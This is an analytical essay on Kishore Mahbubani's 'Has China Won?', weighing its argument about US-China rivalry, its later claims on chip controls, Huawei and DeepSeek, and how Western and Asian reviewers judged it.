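# Kishore Mahbubani's "Has China Won?" and its account of technological rivalry

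## The book and its argument about American strategy

*Has China Won? The Chinese Challenge to American Primacy* is a book about the rivalry between the United States and China by Kishore Mahbubani, a former diplomat from Singapore. Primacy here means being the world's most powerful state, a position Mahbubani believes America is trying to keep. PublicAffairs published the book on 31 March 2020. Mahbubani wrote it before Covid-19, according to Air Mail's review, also titled *Has China Won?* A paperback with a new preface on the second Trump presidency followed in November 2026.

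Mahbubani spent 33 years in Singapore's foreign service and was twice its ambassador to the United Nations, from 1984 to 1989 and from 1998 to 2004. He was then founding dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy until 2017, according to the biography in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2025). He calls himself a friend of both China and the United States. In November 2026 he received an Orchid Award, which China International Communications Group gives to foreigners for cultural exchange, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Asia sees "explosion of cultural confidence," says Singaporean scholar Kishore Mahbubani* (2026).

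The United States and China were already in dispute over technology when the book appeared. Huawei, a Chinese company, was a leading maker of equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars anyone from selling American technology to the listed foreign organisations without a licence. The list is part of America's export controls, the rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The US government introduced broad controls on chips for artificial intelligence in October 2022, after the book was published.

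### A contest without a plan

Mahbubani opens the nine-chapter book with ten questions for American policymakers and a fictional memo warning China's president not to underestimate America. According to Gyanchandani and Singhvi's summary in *Book Review*, the memo lists America's strengths as empowered individuals, openness to foreign talent, strong institutions and the world's best universities. Mahbubani then argues that China's "biggest strategic mistake" was to alienate foreign businesses, above all American ones, which had supported it in Washington. He says America's was to start a contest with China without first working out a comprehensive long-term strategy.

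Mahbubani credits that second point to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who prepared Richard Nixon's opening to China. At a London think tank's online event in May 2020, he said the idea came from a one-on-one lunch with Kissinger and that the book builds on it (Henry Jackson Society, *Event Transcript*, 2020).

In *Has China Won?*, Mahbubani argues that Washington had no strategy in 2020, even though it had tariffs, naval patrols and a blacklist. By strategy he means a decision about ends. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, he asks whether America's main goal should be the livelihood of its 330 million citizens or its primacy, and which should come first where the two conflict. A government that has not decided this can adopt measures that work against each other. His third chapter gives several examples. America left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact meant to keep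 Asia's economies from centring on China. It also acted without its allies and used the dollar as a weapon against Iran, which gave other countries a reason to look for another currency.

Mahbubani outlined a strategy for America in *Can America Lose to China?* (2021). He would halve the defence budget and move the money into research, withdraw all forces from the Middle East, and reverse the Trump administration's trade measures. He would also rejoin the trade pact and sign a free-trade agreement with every country or region that has one with China. He wrote that these steps would terrify the Chinese, but that none of them was politically feasible in America.

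### Kennan's advice and the Cold War in reverse

Mahbubani takes his standard for a good strategy from George Kennan, the American diplomat who made the public case for containing the Soviet Union in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947). Discussing the book in May 2020, he summarized Kennan's advice in four points: to keep up your own society's "spiritual vitality", cultivate friends and allies, avoid insulting your rival, and be humble. He thought America was ignoring all four. A year later he quoted Kennan directly and gave a different list of four: a country that knows what it wants, copes with its internal problems, copes with its responsibilities as a world power, and has spiritual vitality. He judged America to be behind China on each of these.

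Only spiritual vitality appears on both lists. The other points also draw on Kennan, who urged governments dealing with Moscow to stay cool and to leave it room to comply without losing face. But Mahbubani himself arranged Kennan's ideas into "four pieces of advice", and he has arranged them more than once. Still, his argument rests mostly on spiritual vitality, which he defines fairly concretely as whether a society is making its ordinary people's lives better.

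From this he gets his most provocative claim, that America now behaves as the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. He argues that America cannot change course. Lobbyists protect its defence budget, he says, think tanks whose funders have a stake in policy keep opinion in Washington uniform, and the country enters distant wars with no plan for leaving them. He was still making the comparison in Bloomberg's *China Can No Longer Be Stopped* (May 2026), where his interviewer quoted his line that the Soviet Union "behaved unilaterally and ignored international opinion" while America rallied the world to its side. In the same interview he said that neither Democrats nor Republicans had yet worked out a long-term strategy for China.

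### Five false assumptions

The fifth chapter, "Can America Make U-Turns?", ends with five assumptions that Mahbubani thinks Americans must give up. In Gyanchandani and Singhvi's summary they are these:

1. America will inevitably win, as it beat Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. He answers that those challenges were not on the same scale.
2. China's system will collapse, because communist governments always fail in the end. He answers that China's leaders care more about reviving Chinese civilisation than about spreading communism.
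3. America has resources enough to compete without sacrifice or adjustment. He answers that intellectual resources, research above all, will decide future contests.
4. American society is fundamentally just and well ordered, so it needs no restructuring. He answers that it has become a society of classes, in which elections leave the power of the elite intact.
5. Most of humanity will prefer America to a communist dictatorship. He answers that America has lost much of its material and moral capacity to inspire.

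Some of these beliefs are easy to refute. To disprove that America must win or that China must collapse, Mahbubani only has to show that another outcome is possible, and he does. But showing that America could lose does not establish how likely it is to lose.

Mahbubani's claims about American society and world opinion are easier to challenge because they depend more on facts. He later supported the claim about world opinion by comparing two counts. As Singapore's ambassador in the 1980s, he helped to gather almost 150 votes at the United Nations for American-backed resolutions against the Soviet Union. When about two dozen mainly Western countries condemned China's treatment of Muslims in its Xinjiang region, 54 countries signed a statement defending China. The counts suggest that America can no longer assume a majority, but they are weak evidence of what those governments think of the two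 systems, because a government may sign to protect its trade with China.

### Plutocracy against meritocracy

Chapter 7, "The Assumption of Virtue", develops the fourth item on the list. Mahbubani applies the philosopher John Rawls's test that the advantages of the better-off are just only if they also improve the prospects of the worst-off. He argues that America fails this test because money determines its main political decisions. His main example is *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that removed many limits on private money in election campaigns. As Asia Times mentions, he also includes an appendix by the political scientist Stephen Walt against the "myth of American exceptionalism".

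He then states the contest as two conditionals. If a healthy, flexible democracy faces a rigid communist party system, America will prevail. If a rigid plutocracy, meaning rule by the rich, faces a supple meritocracy, China will. Few people would disagree with either conditional, because the adjectives already imply the winner, so the question is which description fits. Mahbubani needs to show both that America is a rigid plutocracy and that China is a supple meritocracy. Rawls and *Citizens United* bear only on the claim about America. To support the claim about China, he told the Henry Jackson Society that the country can now use the brains of all its people for the first time in 4,000 years, but a fellow panellist immediately disputed this.

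### "Both inevitable and avoidable"

In the last chapter, "A Paradoxical Conclusion", Mahbubani does not declare a Chinese victory but argues that the contest between the United States and China is both inevitable and avoidable.

Mahbubani thinks part of the contest between China and America is inevitable. China has about four times America's population, so its economy will become larger while its people are still much poorer. In 2021 he put income per head at about $10,000 in China and $65,000 in America, and reckoned that China's economy would overtake America's once its income per head reached $17,000. He argues that China's government will not stop growing the economy and that the strongest power always tries to stay the strongest. He thinks the contest would have broken out even without Donald Trump or Xi Jinping.

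*Has China Won?* argues that the contest between America and China is avoidable because the two peoples' interests do not conflict. If each government put its own citizens' well-being first, each would gain more from cooperation. America needs infrastructure, which China is very good at building, and climate change threatens both countries. The paradox of calling the contest both inevitable and avoidable is mostly verbal, because the contest is inevitable only as long as governments want what great powers have always wanted.

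Much therefore depends on persuasion, and Mahbubani is not confident that it will work. He told Bloomberg that in geopolitics "common sense doesn't work", because the desire to be number one is too strong. He has kept trying, and in November 2026 he and Li Li called for the two powers to exercise joint leadership on global problems, but not joint domination, in The Straits Times' *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026).

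### What the evidence can carry

Mahbubani supports this case with private conversations, historical analogy and social statistics. These vary in strength as evidence and support different claims.

Mahbubani's central idea, that the American government had no strategy for China, came from a lunch with Kissinger, who had long experience of China and found it plausible. The lunch does not establish the claim, because Kissinger left office in 1977 and the claim is about what later officials planned. Testing it would require planning documents and those officials' own accounts. Mahbubani's public examples are stronger evidence. A government that means to compete with China in Asia but withdraws from its own Asian trade pact does appear to lack a plan.

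Mahbubani's other important source is Stapleton Roy, American ambassador to China from 1991 to 1995, and much of Roy's account can be checked. In 2015 China was building artificial islands on reefs in the Spratlys, a group in the South China Sea that several countries claim. That September, Xi said China did not intend to militarise them. China later militarised them, and many in the West concluded that Xi had broken his word.

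Roy told Mahbubani a different story, which the book gives in a passage quoted on Goodreads. At a press conference with Barack Obama on 25 September 2015, Xi made what Roy considered a reasonable proposal. He supported full implementation of a 2002 declaration on conduct in the South China Sea, which China had signed with the ten states of the South-East Asian association ASEAN. He also called for early agreement on a code of conduct and added the remark about militarisation. In Roy's account, Obama missed the opportunity, the US Navy stepped up its patrols, and China went ahead with militarisation. Mahbubani concludes that Xi "did not renege on a promise" and that the Navy had spurned his offer.

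Part of this is well supported. Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), which uses the Chinese name for the Spratlys, reported Xi's remark the day he made it. The official note to the press conference, on govinfo (2015), confirms that Xi mentioned both the declaration and the code. The order of events is also correct. Mahbubani's column *Red Alert* (2015) dates the USS Lassen's patrol within 12 nautical miles of China's new island at Subi Reef to 27 October, a month after Xi spoke.

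The word "offer" is a problem because an offer has terms, and in Xinhua's report Xi describes what China intends without asking anything of the United States. If he was only stating China's intent, an American patrol did not release him from it. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* reports that Obama said he had told Xi that America would continue to "sail, fly and operate anywhere that international law allows". It adds that Xi's remark surprised many American officials. This is consistent with Roy's complaint that Obama let a chance go by, but equally consistent with nobody in Washington having understood that there was one.

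The claim that China militarised the islands in response to the patrols depends on decisions made in Beijing, and Roy had left the embassy there twenty years earlier. One way to test the claim would be to find out whether China ordered the military facilities before or after 27 October.

Mahbubani also expanded the story when he retold it in May 2020. He said that, according to Roy, Xi had offered to demilitarise the South China Sea and America should have accepted by stopping all its own military activity there. The passage in the book describes no such bargain. Roy's account gives good reason to doubt that Xi simply lied, but it is weak evidence that the US Navy caused the militarisation.

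Mahbubani uses historical analogy best when refuting a generalisation, because a single counterexample is enough. Mishal Husain, who interviewed him for Bloomberg, suggested that Chinese leaders can plan ahead because they never face an election. Mahbubani replied that the United States had defeated the authoritarian Soviet Union while holding elections every four years.

Mahbubani's reversed Cold War analogy, which casts America in the Soviet role, is harder to use for prediction. The first false assumption he identifies is that we can tell from America's Cold War victory who will win this time. Yet he relies on the Cold War for his claim that the society that looks after its people better will win. He may be right that the cause carries over when the result does not, but a single past contest cannot establish it. America also seems a strange fit for the Soviet role given his own memo to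 China's president, which describes its openness to talent and its leading universities.

Mahbubani's main social statistic has changed over time. In the book, as Air Mail quotes it, he writes that the average income of the bottom half of Americans "has declined over a 30-year period". By 2021 he was writing of three decades of "stagnation", and in 2026 he said that the bottom half had not seen its standard of living improve in several decades. Bloomberg's note to that remark cites the economist Angus Deaton, who found "little or no improvement" for less-educated Americans over more than fifty years. Deaton's finding supports stagnation but not a decline, and less-educated Americans overlap with the bottom half but are not the same group.

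Mahbubani acknowledges that the bottom half of Americans is still better off than the bottom half of Chinese, whose incomes are rising much faster from a lower start. Poor countries that grow at all often grow faster than rich ones, so the difference in pace is weaker evidence about the two political systems than he suggests. He also asserted in 2021 that the treatment of the bottom half will decide the contest, which income figures cannot show. For that claim he relies on Kennan, who was writing about the Soviet Union.

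## What Mahbubani says about Huawei, chips and innovation

Technology is a side subject in *Has China Won?* (2020), and Mahbubani usually raises it while discussing trade, public spending or money. He finished the book more than two years before the October 2022 controls on advanced AI chips, which developers use to train and run large AI models, and the release of ChatGPT a month later. His claims about chip controls and AI therefore come from later essays and interviews.

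### Why American business stood aside

Mahbubani's main technology claim of 2020 is part of his account of China's "biggest strategic mistake", alienating American business. In a conversation transcribed on VoiceTube, he said that companies with large profits in China had "always applied the brakes" when the United States seemed to be heading for a struggle with China. His interviewer suggested as an example that the US Treasury's currency reports always stopped short of calling China a manipulator, and Mahbubani agreed. The Treasury did use the label in August 2019, during the trade war, which fits his account fairly well.

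Mahbubani said that when Donald Trump began the trade war with China, the logical thing would have been for American companies to tell him to stop, but "they just stepped aside". A review on the website of the Australian Institute of International Affairs lists the reasons he gives in the book: China had forced foreign firms to transfer intellectual property, stolen more of it, broken into computer networks and failed to keep agreements, and its officials had grown arrogant after the 2008 financial crisis. In a review on Viet-Studies, Max Hastings also noted how strongly Mahbubani condemned this behaviour.

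Mahbubani concedes that Chinese firms enjoyed fairer treatment abroad than foreign firms did in China, according to the writer Derek Sivers, whose published notes keep close to the book's wording. But he does not accept every American complaint. He points out that under World Trade Organization rules developed countries have "the obligation" to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to less developed ones. He also says no credible calculation shows that American GDP would be more than one percent higher even if China had granted every American economic request.

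The point about trade rules is weak. The provision, Article 66.2 of the organisation's agreement on intellectual property, concerns the least developed countries, a United Nations category that has never included China. It also asks the governments of rich countries to encourage technology transfers and does not allow host governments to compel them.

Mahbubani's explanation of the trade war is also incomplete. Resentment may explain why companies kept quiet, but Trump might have gone ahead even if they had objected.

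### Research, talent and the dollar

Mahbubani claims that research will decide future contests, and he also argues that American defence spending helps China. In *Kishore Mahbubani on China’s Rise, America’s Dysfunction, and the Need for Cooperation*, a Current Affairs interview from Trump's second term, Nathan Robinson cited his line that this spending is a "geopolitical gift" to China. Mahbubani reasons that the two countries could not fight without destroying each other, so America will never use the weapons against China and the money is wasted. He added in the interview that drones are now as good as piloted jets and that missiles have turned aircraft carriers into "sitting ducks". In 2021 he had proposed halving the defence budget, and he now thought that even a quarter of it might be enough.

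Defence and research overlap more than Mahbubani allows. The US military developed GPS, and he later used satellite navigation as an example of a technology China had to build for itself. He could answer that he objects to outdated weapons that lobbyists protect. That is a better argument, but it concerns what the Pentagon buys more than how much it should spend.

In the memo to Xi Jinping, Mahbubani lists America's universities and foreign-born chief executives among its strengths, which shows that he did not think the country was finished as an innovator. The book also quotes Rafael Reif, then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who warned that if America's only response to China's ambition is to lock its doors, "we will lock ourselves into mediocrity". Mahbubani applies the warning to China too, saying that it had locked itself into mediocrity when it cut itself off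 from the world.

He has since suggested that the flow of talent is changing direction, telling Current Affairs that Chinese graduates of Ivy League universities are going home and that professors are too. He gave no figures, but if many of them are returning, one of the American advantages he described to Xi is shrinking.

The book's most specific technological forecast is about money. According to Asia Times, Mahbubani describes an August 2019 forum at which Mu Changchun, an official at China's central bank, said the bank was "close" to issuing its own cryptocurrency. Two months later, Xi made blockchain, a shared record of transactions, a national priority. Mahbubani connects these plans to America's use of the dollar against Iran, which led France, Germany and Britain to set up INSTEX, a channel for trading with Iran without dollars.

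INSTEX was small, but Mahbubani thought China and Russia might one day copy it. He compares the dollar system to a Jenga tower, which can fall when a player removes just one block. In a passage on Goodreads, he writes that American banks would suffer most if the dollar lost its dominance, because so much of their revenue depends on it.

Mahbubani says only that the dollar-based system "could" come down, "rapidly or slowly", which is hard to prove wrong. He makes a good case that other countries have a motive to avoid the dollar, and a digital yuan would give them a means. But it would not by itself make them want to hold yuan, which China's government makes difficult to move out of the country, so the forecast needs more than the technology he describes.

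### How much the book says about Huawei

Huawei seems to have only a small part in Mahbubani's argument, despite the company's prominence in 2020. Financial Review's *The book you need if you want to understand China right now* mentions it in only one sentence, saying that America "rejects efforts by Huawei to join the 5G networks". The reviewer lists this among the ways Mahbubani thinks Washington blocks China's legitimate interests, along with America's closer strategic ties across Asia and its criticism of China over Xinjiang.

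Sivers's notes on the book run to well over a hundred lines and cover subjects as varied as Japanese democracy and the population of Africa, but they mention neither Huawei nor 5G. The notes are one reader's selection, so they can't show how many pages Huawei gets, but it would be odd for a major theme to be missing from them.

In that list, Huawei is an example of American hostility. The reviewer's sentence does not cover whether the company's equipment was safe or whether Huawei could survive without American parts. Mahbubani discussed its survival in 2023, after it released a new phone.

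### From decoupling to chip controls

Mahbubani published his first essay devoted to the technology contest, *The Lose-Lose Tech War*, in Project Syndicate in May 2022, five months before the chip controls. He wrote it with Tony Chan, a mathematician who was president of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Mahbubani and Chan (2022) wrote that too many American leaders expected decoupling, the deliberate cutting of economic ties, to cripple China's ability to catch up. They thought attempts by either country to derail the other's progress "stand little chance of success, and will likely backfire". They wanted the two governments to cooperate on science instead, above all on climate change.

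Their evidence was China's dynamism over the previous four decades. But for most of that time China was buying American technology and selling to American customers, and Mahbubani himself dates China's most explosive growth from its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its past success is therefore weak evidence of how it would do without access to the American economy.

In January 2023, three months after the controls began, Mahbubani (2023) conceded in *The new geopolitical challenges* that pressure for decoupling was strong. But he stressed that many large American companies still relied on China to make their products and to buy them.

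*America Can't Stop China's Rise* (Chan, Harburg and Mahbubani, 2023), published in Foreign Policy that September, is the fullest statement of his views on chips. His co-author Ben Harburg is a managing partner at the investment firm MSA Capital. By then Washington had also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making equipment, and had moved to limit American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology.

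Chan and colleagues give historical examples of China developing technologies that other countries had tried to withhold. The Soviet Union withheld nuclear weapons technology from China, which tested its own bomb in 1964. The Clinton administration tried to restrict China's access to satellite technology in 1993, and thirty years later China had 541 satellites in space. After America restricted access to GPS data in 1999, China built BeiDou, which had 45 satellites in 2023, compared with 31 for GPS.

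These successes are real, but they support the conclusion less well than they seem to. Chan and colleagues first describe an American attempt to "slow" China, then argue that nobody can "stop" it. BeiDou did not offer full global service until 2020, two decades after the restriction, and a delay that long would more than satisfy a government that hoped to stay ahead in AI for a few years.

The cases are also all ones in which China succeeded. It has been less successful with jet engines, and in 2023 it was still buying those for its new airliner, the C919, from abroad. A state can build a bomb or a satellite network at almost any cost, but a chip maker has to produce large numbers of working chips at a price customers will pay, while its foreign competitors keep improving theirs.

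Their economic argument is stronger. Chinese firms bought $70.5 billion worth of chips from American companies in 2019, about 37% of those companies' global sales. American chip makers spent part of that money on research, which kept them ahead. Chan and colleagues cite the US Chamber of Commerce's estimate that a complete ban on sales to China would cost the industry:

| Item | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
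| Annual revenue | $83 billion |
| Annual research budget | at least $12 billion |
| Capital spending | $13 billion |
| Jobs | 124,000 |

The controls of October 2022 were much narrower than a complete ban. American firms could still sell China ordinary chips, so these figures describe a policy that Washington had not adopted. The argument also depends on the essay's claim that there is "no other global demand base to replace China", because a company that can sell the same chips to someone else keeps its research budget.

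Chan and colleagues also expected China to retaliate. It had already restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and banned some chips from the American company Micron, which made over a quarter of its sales in China. They estimated America would need at least three to five years to build its own mines and processing plants for such materials, not counting time for permits and training. They saw America's failure to plan for this as more evidence that it had no comprehensive strategy.

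Chan and colleagues make the boldest forecast, calling it a "long-term inevitability" that China will build a complete chip industry. They say American bans made China start far earlier than it otherwise would have, and that it was content to keep buying American chips until Washington cut off parts to Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker. This is hard to reconcile with China's earlier policies. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later, well before those bans. It already had the ambition, though the bans may have added urgency and given Chinese firms a reason to buy from each other.

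Huawei has a larger role in this essay. Its Mate 60 Pro phone, which had just gone on sale, used a 5G chip made in China, and Chan and colleagues take this as proof that the sanctions were unwise. The phone shows that China could make a chip that Washington had tried to keep from Huawei, but not how many such chips China could make, at what cost, or whether it could match the much larger processors that AI developers use.

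The essay also gives some reason to doubt Mahbubani's older claim that friendlier treatment of American firms would have saved China from the trade war. The chief executives of Qualcomm, Intel and Nvidia had gone to Washington to warn against the controls, and the industry's trade association had asked the government to hold off on new ones. Despite this lobbying by a rich industry, the existing controls were still in place.

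Chan and colleagues would keep narrow restrictions aimed at specific threats to national security, and they would start a regular dialogue between leading scientists from the two countries. They call AI a potential "doomsday" technology and worry that it would grow unchecked under two separate technological systems, each with its own rules.

By October 2024 Mahbubani had returned to the question of what America was trying to achieve. In SCMP's *China’s ‘wiser’ long-term strategy paves way to No 1 world power* (2024), he discussed the Biden administration's phrase "small yard, high fence", which means guarding a few sensitive technologies closely. He described the policy as an attempt to deprive China of sophisticated technologies and complained that nobody had said what would count as an American victory.

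The administration did state an aim. Chan and colleagues quote Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saying that the controls covered only technology that "could tilt the military balance". Mahbubani evidently does not believe him, and the breadth of the measures gives him some grounds for doubt, but that does not mean there was no aim.

Mahbubani also told SCMP that Trump had imposed "a few trade tariffs but did not go beyond that". This overlooks the measures against ZTE and Huawei during Trump's first term, which Mahbubani had discussed a year earlier.

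### DeepSeek and AI

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. It rivalled leading American systems. Two months later an interviewer cited it when he asked Mahbubani whether China had won. Mahbubani pointed to the question mark in his book's title. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), he said that DeepSeek, like China's batteries and electric cars, showed how serious a mistake it was to underestimate China. He then repeated the advice from his memo to Xi that China must not underestimate America either, because of its "culture of innovation and entrepreneurship".

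Mahbubani told China Daily, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that the United States had been confident nobody could catch up with it in AI, "certainly not China", because it had restricted exports of the most advanced chips (Wang, 2025, in *Scholar*). He found DeepSeek's quick rise to parity with American models particularly impressive. He also expected AI to disrupt societies and international relations, which he thought made talks between the two countries more urgent.

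DeepSeek is good evidence against the view that the controls would keep China from building a strong model at all, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Whether they did depends on which chips DeepSeek used, when it bought them and what it could have done with more, and the published interview does not cover any of this.

Mahbubani made his most sweeping statements about chips in the Current Affairs interview. He said that China's share of "the semiconductor market" had gone from 10% to 50% despite the sanctions. He did not say whether he meant chips China makes or chips it buys, or whether he was counting all chips or only some kinds, and the figure would be very different depending on which he meant. He also said that by giving up 30% of its revenue, the American industry would "lose all your R and D budget". In his 2023 essay, he had written that a complete ban would cut research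 spending by at least $12 billion, which is serious but not the loss of the whole budget.

Mahbubani does not seem to believe that America has lost its ability to compete. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Max Chernov that only the United States could produce companies like Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook. He credited this to "Darwinian" competition, in which the state does not rescue failing firms, and gave the fall of Kodak as an example (the transcript is also from The Singju Post). This argument is consistent with the memo to Xi, and it is more convincing than his account of American chip makers losing all their research money.

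Mahbubani was talking about economic growth when he told Bloomberg in May 2026 that "China can no longer be stopped". The edited interview mentions neither chips nor AI, so the headline is not his judgment of the chip controls.

In its description of the November 2026 edition, the publisher mentions the new preface but no other change to the text, and does not mention AI, chips or Huawei.

### Claims that events can test

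1. American business did little to oppose the trade war because China had alienated it. (2020)
2. Research and other intellectual resources will decide future contests. (2020)
3. China's digital currency could help to weaken the dollar's role in world trade. (2020)
4. Attempts to derail China's technological progress will probably fail and backfire. (Added in May 2022)
5. China will build a complete chip industry of its own, and American controls will make it do so sooner. (Added in September 2023)
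6. No other market can replace China for American chip makers, so the controls will shrink their research budgets. (Added in September 2023)
7. Other chip-producing countries will break ranks and sell to China. (Added in September 2023)
8. DeepSeek reached parity with American models despite the limits on chip exports. (Added in April 2025)
9. China's share of the semiconductor market rose from 10% to 50% despite the sanctions. (Added during Trump's second term)

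## How reviewers in the West and Asia judged the book

Reviewers of *Has China Won?* wrote little about technology. They mostly asked whether Mahbubani had treated America and China fairly. Reviewers in Britain, India and Turkey largely agreed that he describes America's faults well but is too gentle with China's government.

### Western reviews

The historian Max Hastings was among the first to review the book, in the Sunday Times on 26 April 2020. *Has China Won? by Kishore Mahbubani review* (Hastings, 2020) called it "a blistering analysis" of America's fall from grace and accepted most of it. Hastings denied that the book was anti-American, because Mahbubani respects what the United States has been and hopes it will recover. He complained mainly that Mahbubani lets Chinese authoritarianism off "far too lightly".

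Prospect's reviewer (June 2020) called the book a "bracing corrective" to Western-centred views. But the reviewer, writing on a day when photographs of handcuffed students in Hong Kong were in the news, asked whether Beijing had won if it could not persuade the young people of one of its most advanced regions.

The warmest Western review appeared in the American magazine The National Interest in September 2020. The reviewer called the book "highly authoritative" and thought Mahbubani had carefully balanced both sides.

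Oliver Farry was much harder on the book in the Irish Times, advising anyone with a serious interest in China to look elsewhere. Writing in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, he picked out Mahbubani's statement that the prospect of a direct war between Europe and Russia was "practically zero". Mahbubani had, however, allowed for proxy wars in places like Ukraine.

The sharpest criticism came from *Not yet, possibly never*, an unsigned newsletter review from China Books Review, which compared the book to "a series of clippings from the op-ed pages". The reviewer disclosed a connection with a report that Mahbubani dismisses, on Chinese interference in open societies, and so was not disinterested. Even so, the reviewer thought Americans should listen to Mahbubani, and agreed that their country must repair its own society and stop telling others to choose a side.

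John West, in Australian Outlook, also gave the book a mixed review. Writing after Joe Biden's election, he found it "riddled with questionable assertions" but worth reading for its plea that the United States and China try to understand each other.

### Asian reviews

In 2020, Asia Times published the most enthusiastic review from Asia. The reviewer admired Mahbubani's effort to understand China from the inside and judged him "far from being a disciple" of the Communist Party.

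Ling Tek Soon, a specialist in Chinese politics at the University of Malaya, was also sympathetic. In *Did Humankind Win the battle?*, written in Chinese, Ling (2020) thought Mahbubani cared less about who wins than about getting the two powers to cooperate on climate change and trade. But Ling also reported that Mahbubani predicts victory for the meritocratic side, without mentioning that the prediction in the book is conditional.

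The Indian reviewer M.R. Narayan Swamy called Mahbubani "too sympathetic to Beijing" in his Mainstream Weekly review, *China's Challenge to America* (2023), but he also called the book "important and path-breaking", partly because Mahbubani brings an Asian perspective. Swamy also faulted him for leaving out Covid-19, but this criticism is unfair because Mahbubani finished the book before the pandemic.

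M. A. Gul, writing for a research institute at Pakistan's National Defence University in November 2024, praised the book and attributed the charge that Mahbubani plays down human rights abuses to unnamed "critics". Gul did question the book's view of the developing world, where many countries still value democratic government and the rule of law more than Mahbubani suggests.

Muhammet Enes Doğanlar, in a Turkish journal of East Asian studies (2023), recommended the book as an easy introduction but found it inadequate and one-sided. Like Farry, Doğanlar objected that Mahbubani dwells on thousands of years of Chinese civilisation and passes over the Communist Party's seven decades in power. Both reviewers name Xinjiang, Tibet, Mongolia and Taiwan as the places he overlooks, so their judgements may not be independent.

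Opinion divided partly by region. Six of the seven reviewers in Western outlets found Mahbubani too kind to China in some respect, counting the columnist in Australia's Financial Review who thought he appeared to "sugar-coat" the Communist Party. Two of the five in Asian and Turkish outlets did, and Gul passed the criticism on. A dozen reviews is a small sample, and a reviewer may have ties to a region other than the outlet's. West teaches in Tokyo, while the Asia Times reviewer published a book about the "Asian Century" in Brazil in 1997. A reviewer's opinion of American foreign policy seems a better guide than region to their view of the book. The two warmest reviews, one American and one Asian, came from people who already thought Washington's China policy was bad.

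The publisher's endorsements can't be used to test this, because a publisher prints only praise. PublicAffairs's page for the book lists endorsements from the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf, the political scientist Graham Allison and Singapore's former foreign minister George Yeo, among others. Another endorser, Stephen Walt, also wrote the essay in the book's appendix. The page quotes Asia Times and the National Interest but none of the critical reviews.

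Mahbubani says in his acknowledgments that he knew finding an American publisher would be a challenge. The American Interest's reviewer (March 2020) found this "quite incredible", since Americans were buying so many books about China. But the reviewer's examples were alarmist books about Chinese plans for supremacy, and their sales are poor evidence that publishers wanted a book urging Americans to be less alarmed.

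### Technology in the reviews

None of these reviewers examined Mahbubani's technology claims closely. Asia Times gave them the most space, discussing blockchain and the digital yuan, but its reviewer simply agreed with him and called the new currency "imminent". Prospect's reviewer mentioned China's ability to innovate in half a sentence.

Swamy and Doğanlar discussed forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft in more detail, but they summarised Mahbubani's claims without checking them. Doğanlar also repeated Mahbubani's figures on American companies' earnings in China. General Motors sold 3.64 million cars there in 2018, about 42% of its total. Doğanlar wrote that Boeing's revenue rose tenfold between 1993 and 2017, from $1.2 million to about $12 billion. That would be a ten-thousandfold increase, so the first figure was presumably meant to be $1.2 billion.

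The reviewer for China Books Review came closest to discussing technology policy, proposing that America keep people with ties to the Chinese military out of campus research without casting suspicion on tens of thousands of other Chinese students. This was the reviewer's own proposal and did not test any of the book's claims.

Most of the reviewers wrote before the chip controls of October 2022, and Swamy, Doğanlar and Gul, who wrote afterwards, did not mention them. Neither the praise nor the criticism is therefore evidence of whether Mahbubani was right about technology.

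### Unequal scrutiny of the two countries

The charge that Mahbubani sympathises with Beijing combines several objections, and a good reply to one may do nothing for another.

The most common criticism is that Mahbubani scrutinizes America much more closely than China. Farry considers him "lucid about the US" but content to repeat Beijing's talking points about China, such as the claim that poor housing and unequal incomes caused the 2019 Hong Kong protests. China Books Review complains that he asks hard questions of American strategists but none of China's leaders. When China punished Norway over the Nobel Peace Prize for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, Mahbubani called it "normal behavior" for a great power whose interests had been damaged.

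Mahbubani does criticise China. He devotes a chapter to its "biggest strategic mistake", and Ling notes his remarks about the arrogance of Chinese officials. He also warns Beijing against pressing its smaller neighbours for short-term gains, according to the National Interest's reviewer. In an interview in May 2020 he called the succession to Xi Jinping China's "number one challenge", because a system that relies on a good ruler is in danger once he goes. When the interviewer pressed him, he said he had no doubt that China's leaders were thinking about it.

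Mahbubani's chapter on China's mistake answers the charge that he finds no fault with China, but not Hastings's complaint about repression. The chapter is about how China treated American companies, and a government can treat foreign investors well while jailing its critics.

Mahbubani's better defence is that he is a friend of both countries and is mainly advising Americans in this book, so he naturally concentrates on America's faults. That is a fair defence of the chapters on American strategy, but not of his comparison of the two political systems, where he has to examine China as closely as America.

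### Sources on China

Farry also objects that Mahbubani cites plenty of sources and statistics on American society but far fewer on China, and that those on China are all in English and mostly Western. The two conversations that matter most to the book's argument were both with Americans, Kissinger and Stapleton Roy.

Admirers point to Mahbubani's experience. The National Interest's reviewer stresses his three decades as a diplomat, and Asia Times credits him with "insider knowledge". That experience is useful for judging how Chinese officials think and negotiate, but less useful for supporting his claims about what people in a poor inland province think of their government.

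The National Interest's reviewer cites a good Western source that supports Mahbubani on the Party's popularity. Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center found that Chinese citizens' satisfaction with their government had risen "virtually across the board", and that people in poorer inland regions were more likely to report an increase. Some of those surveyed may have been careful about what they told a stranger, but the survey is much better evidence than a diplomat's impressions.

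One of Farry's two objections also weakens the other. If Mahbubani's sources are overwhelmingly Western, he did not get his view of China mainly from Chinese government documents. He may still have ended up close to Beijing's position, but the footnotes don't show how.

### Demography, debt and property

Several critics think Mahbubani leaves out the problems most likely to slow China down. Farry names China's ageing population and property bubble. West adds debt and weak productivity growth, and China Books Review's writer thinks the government can do little to reverse the demographic problem.

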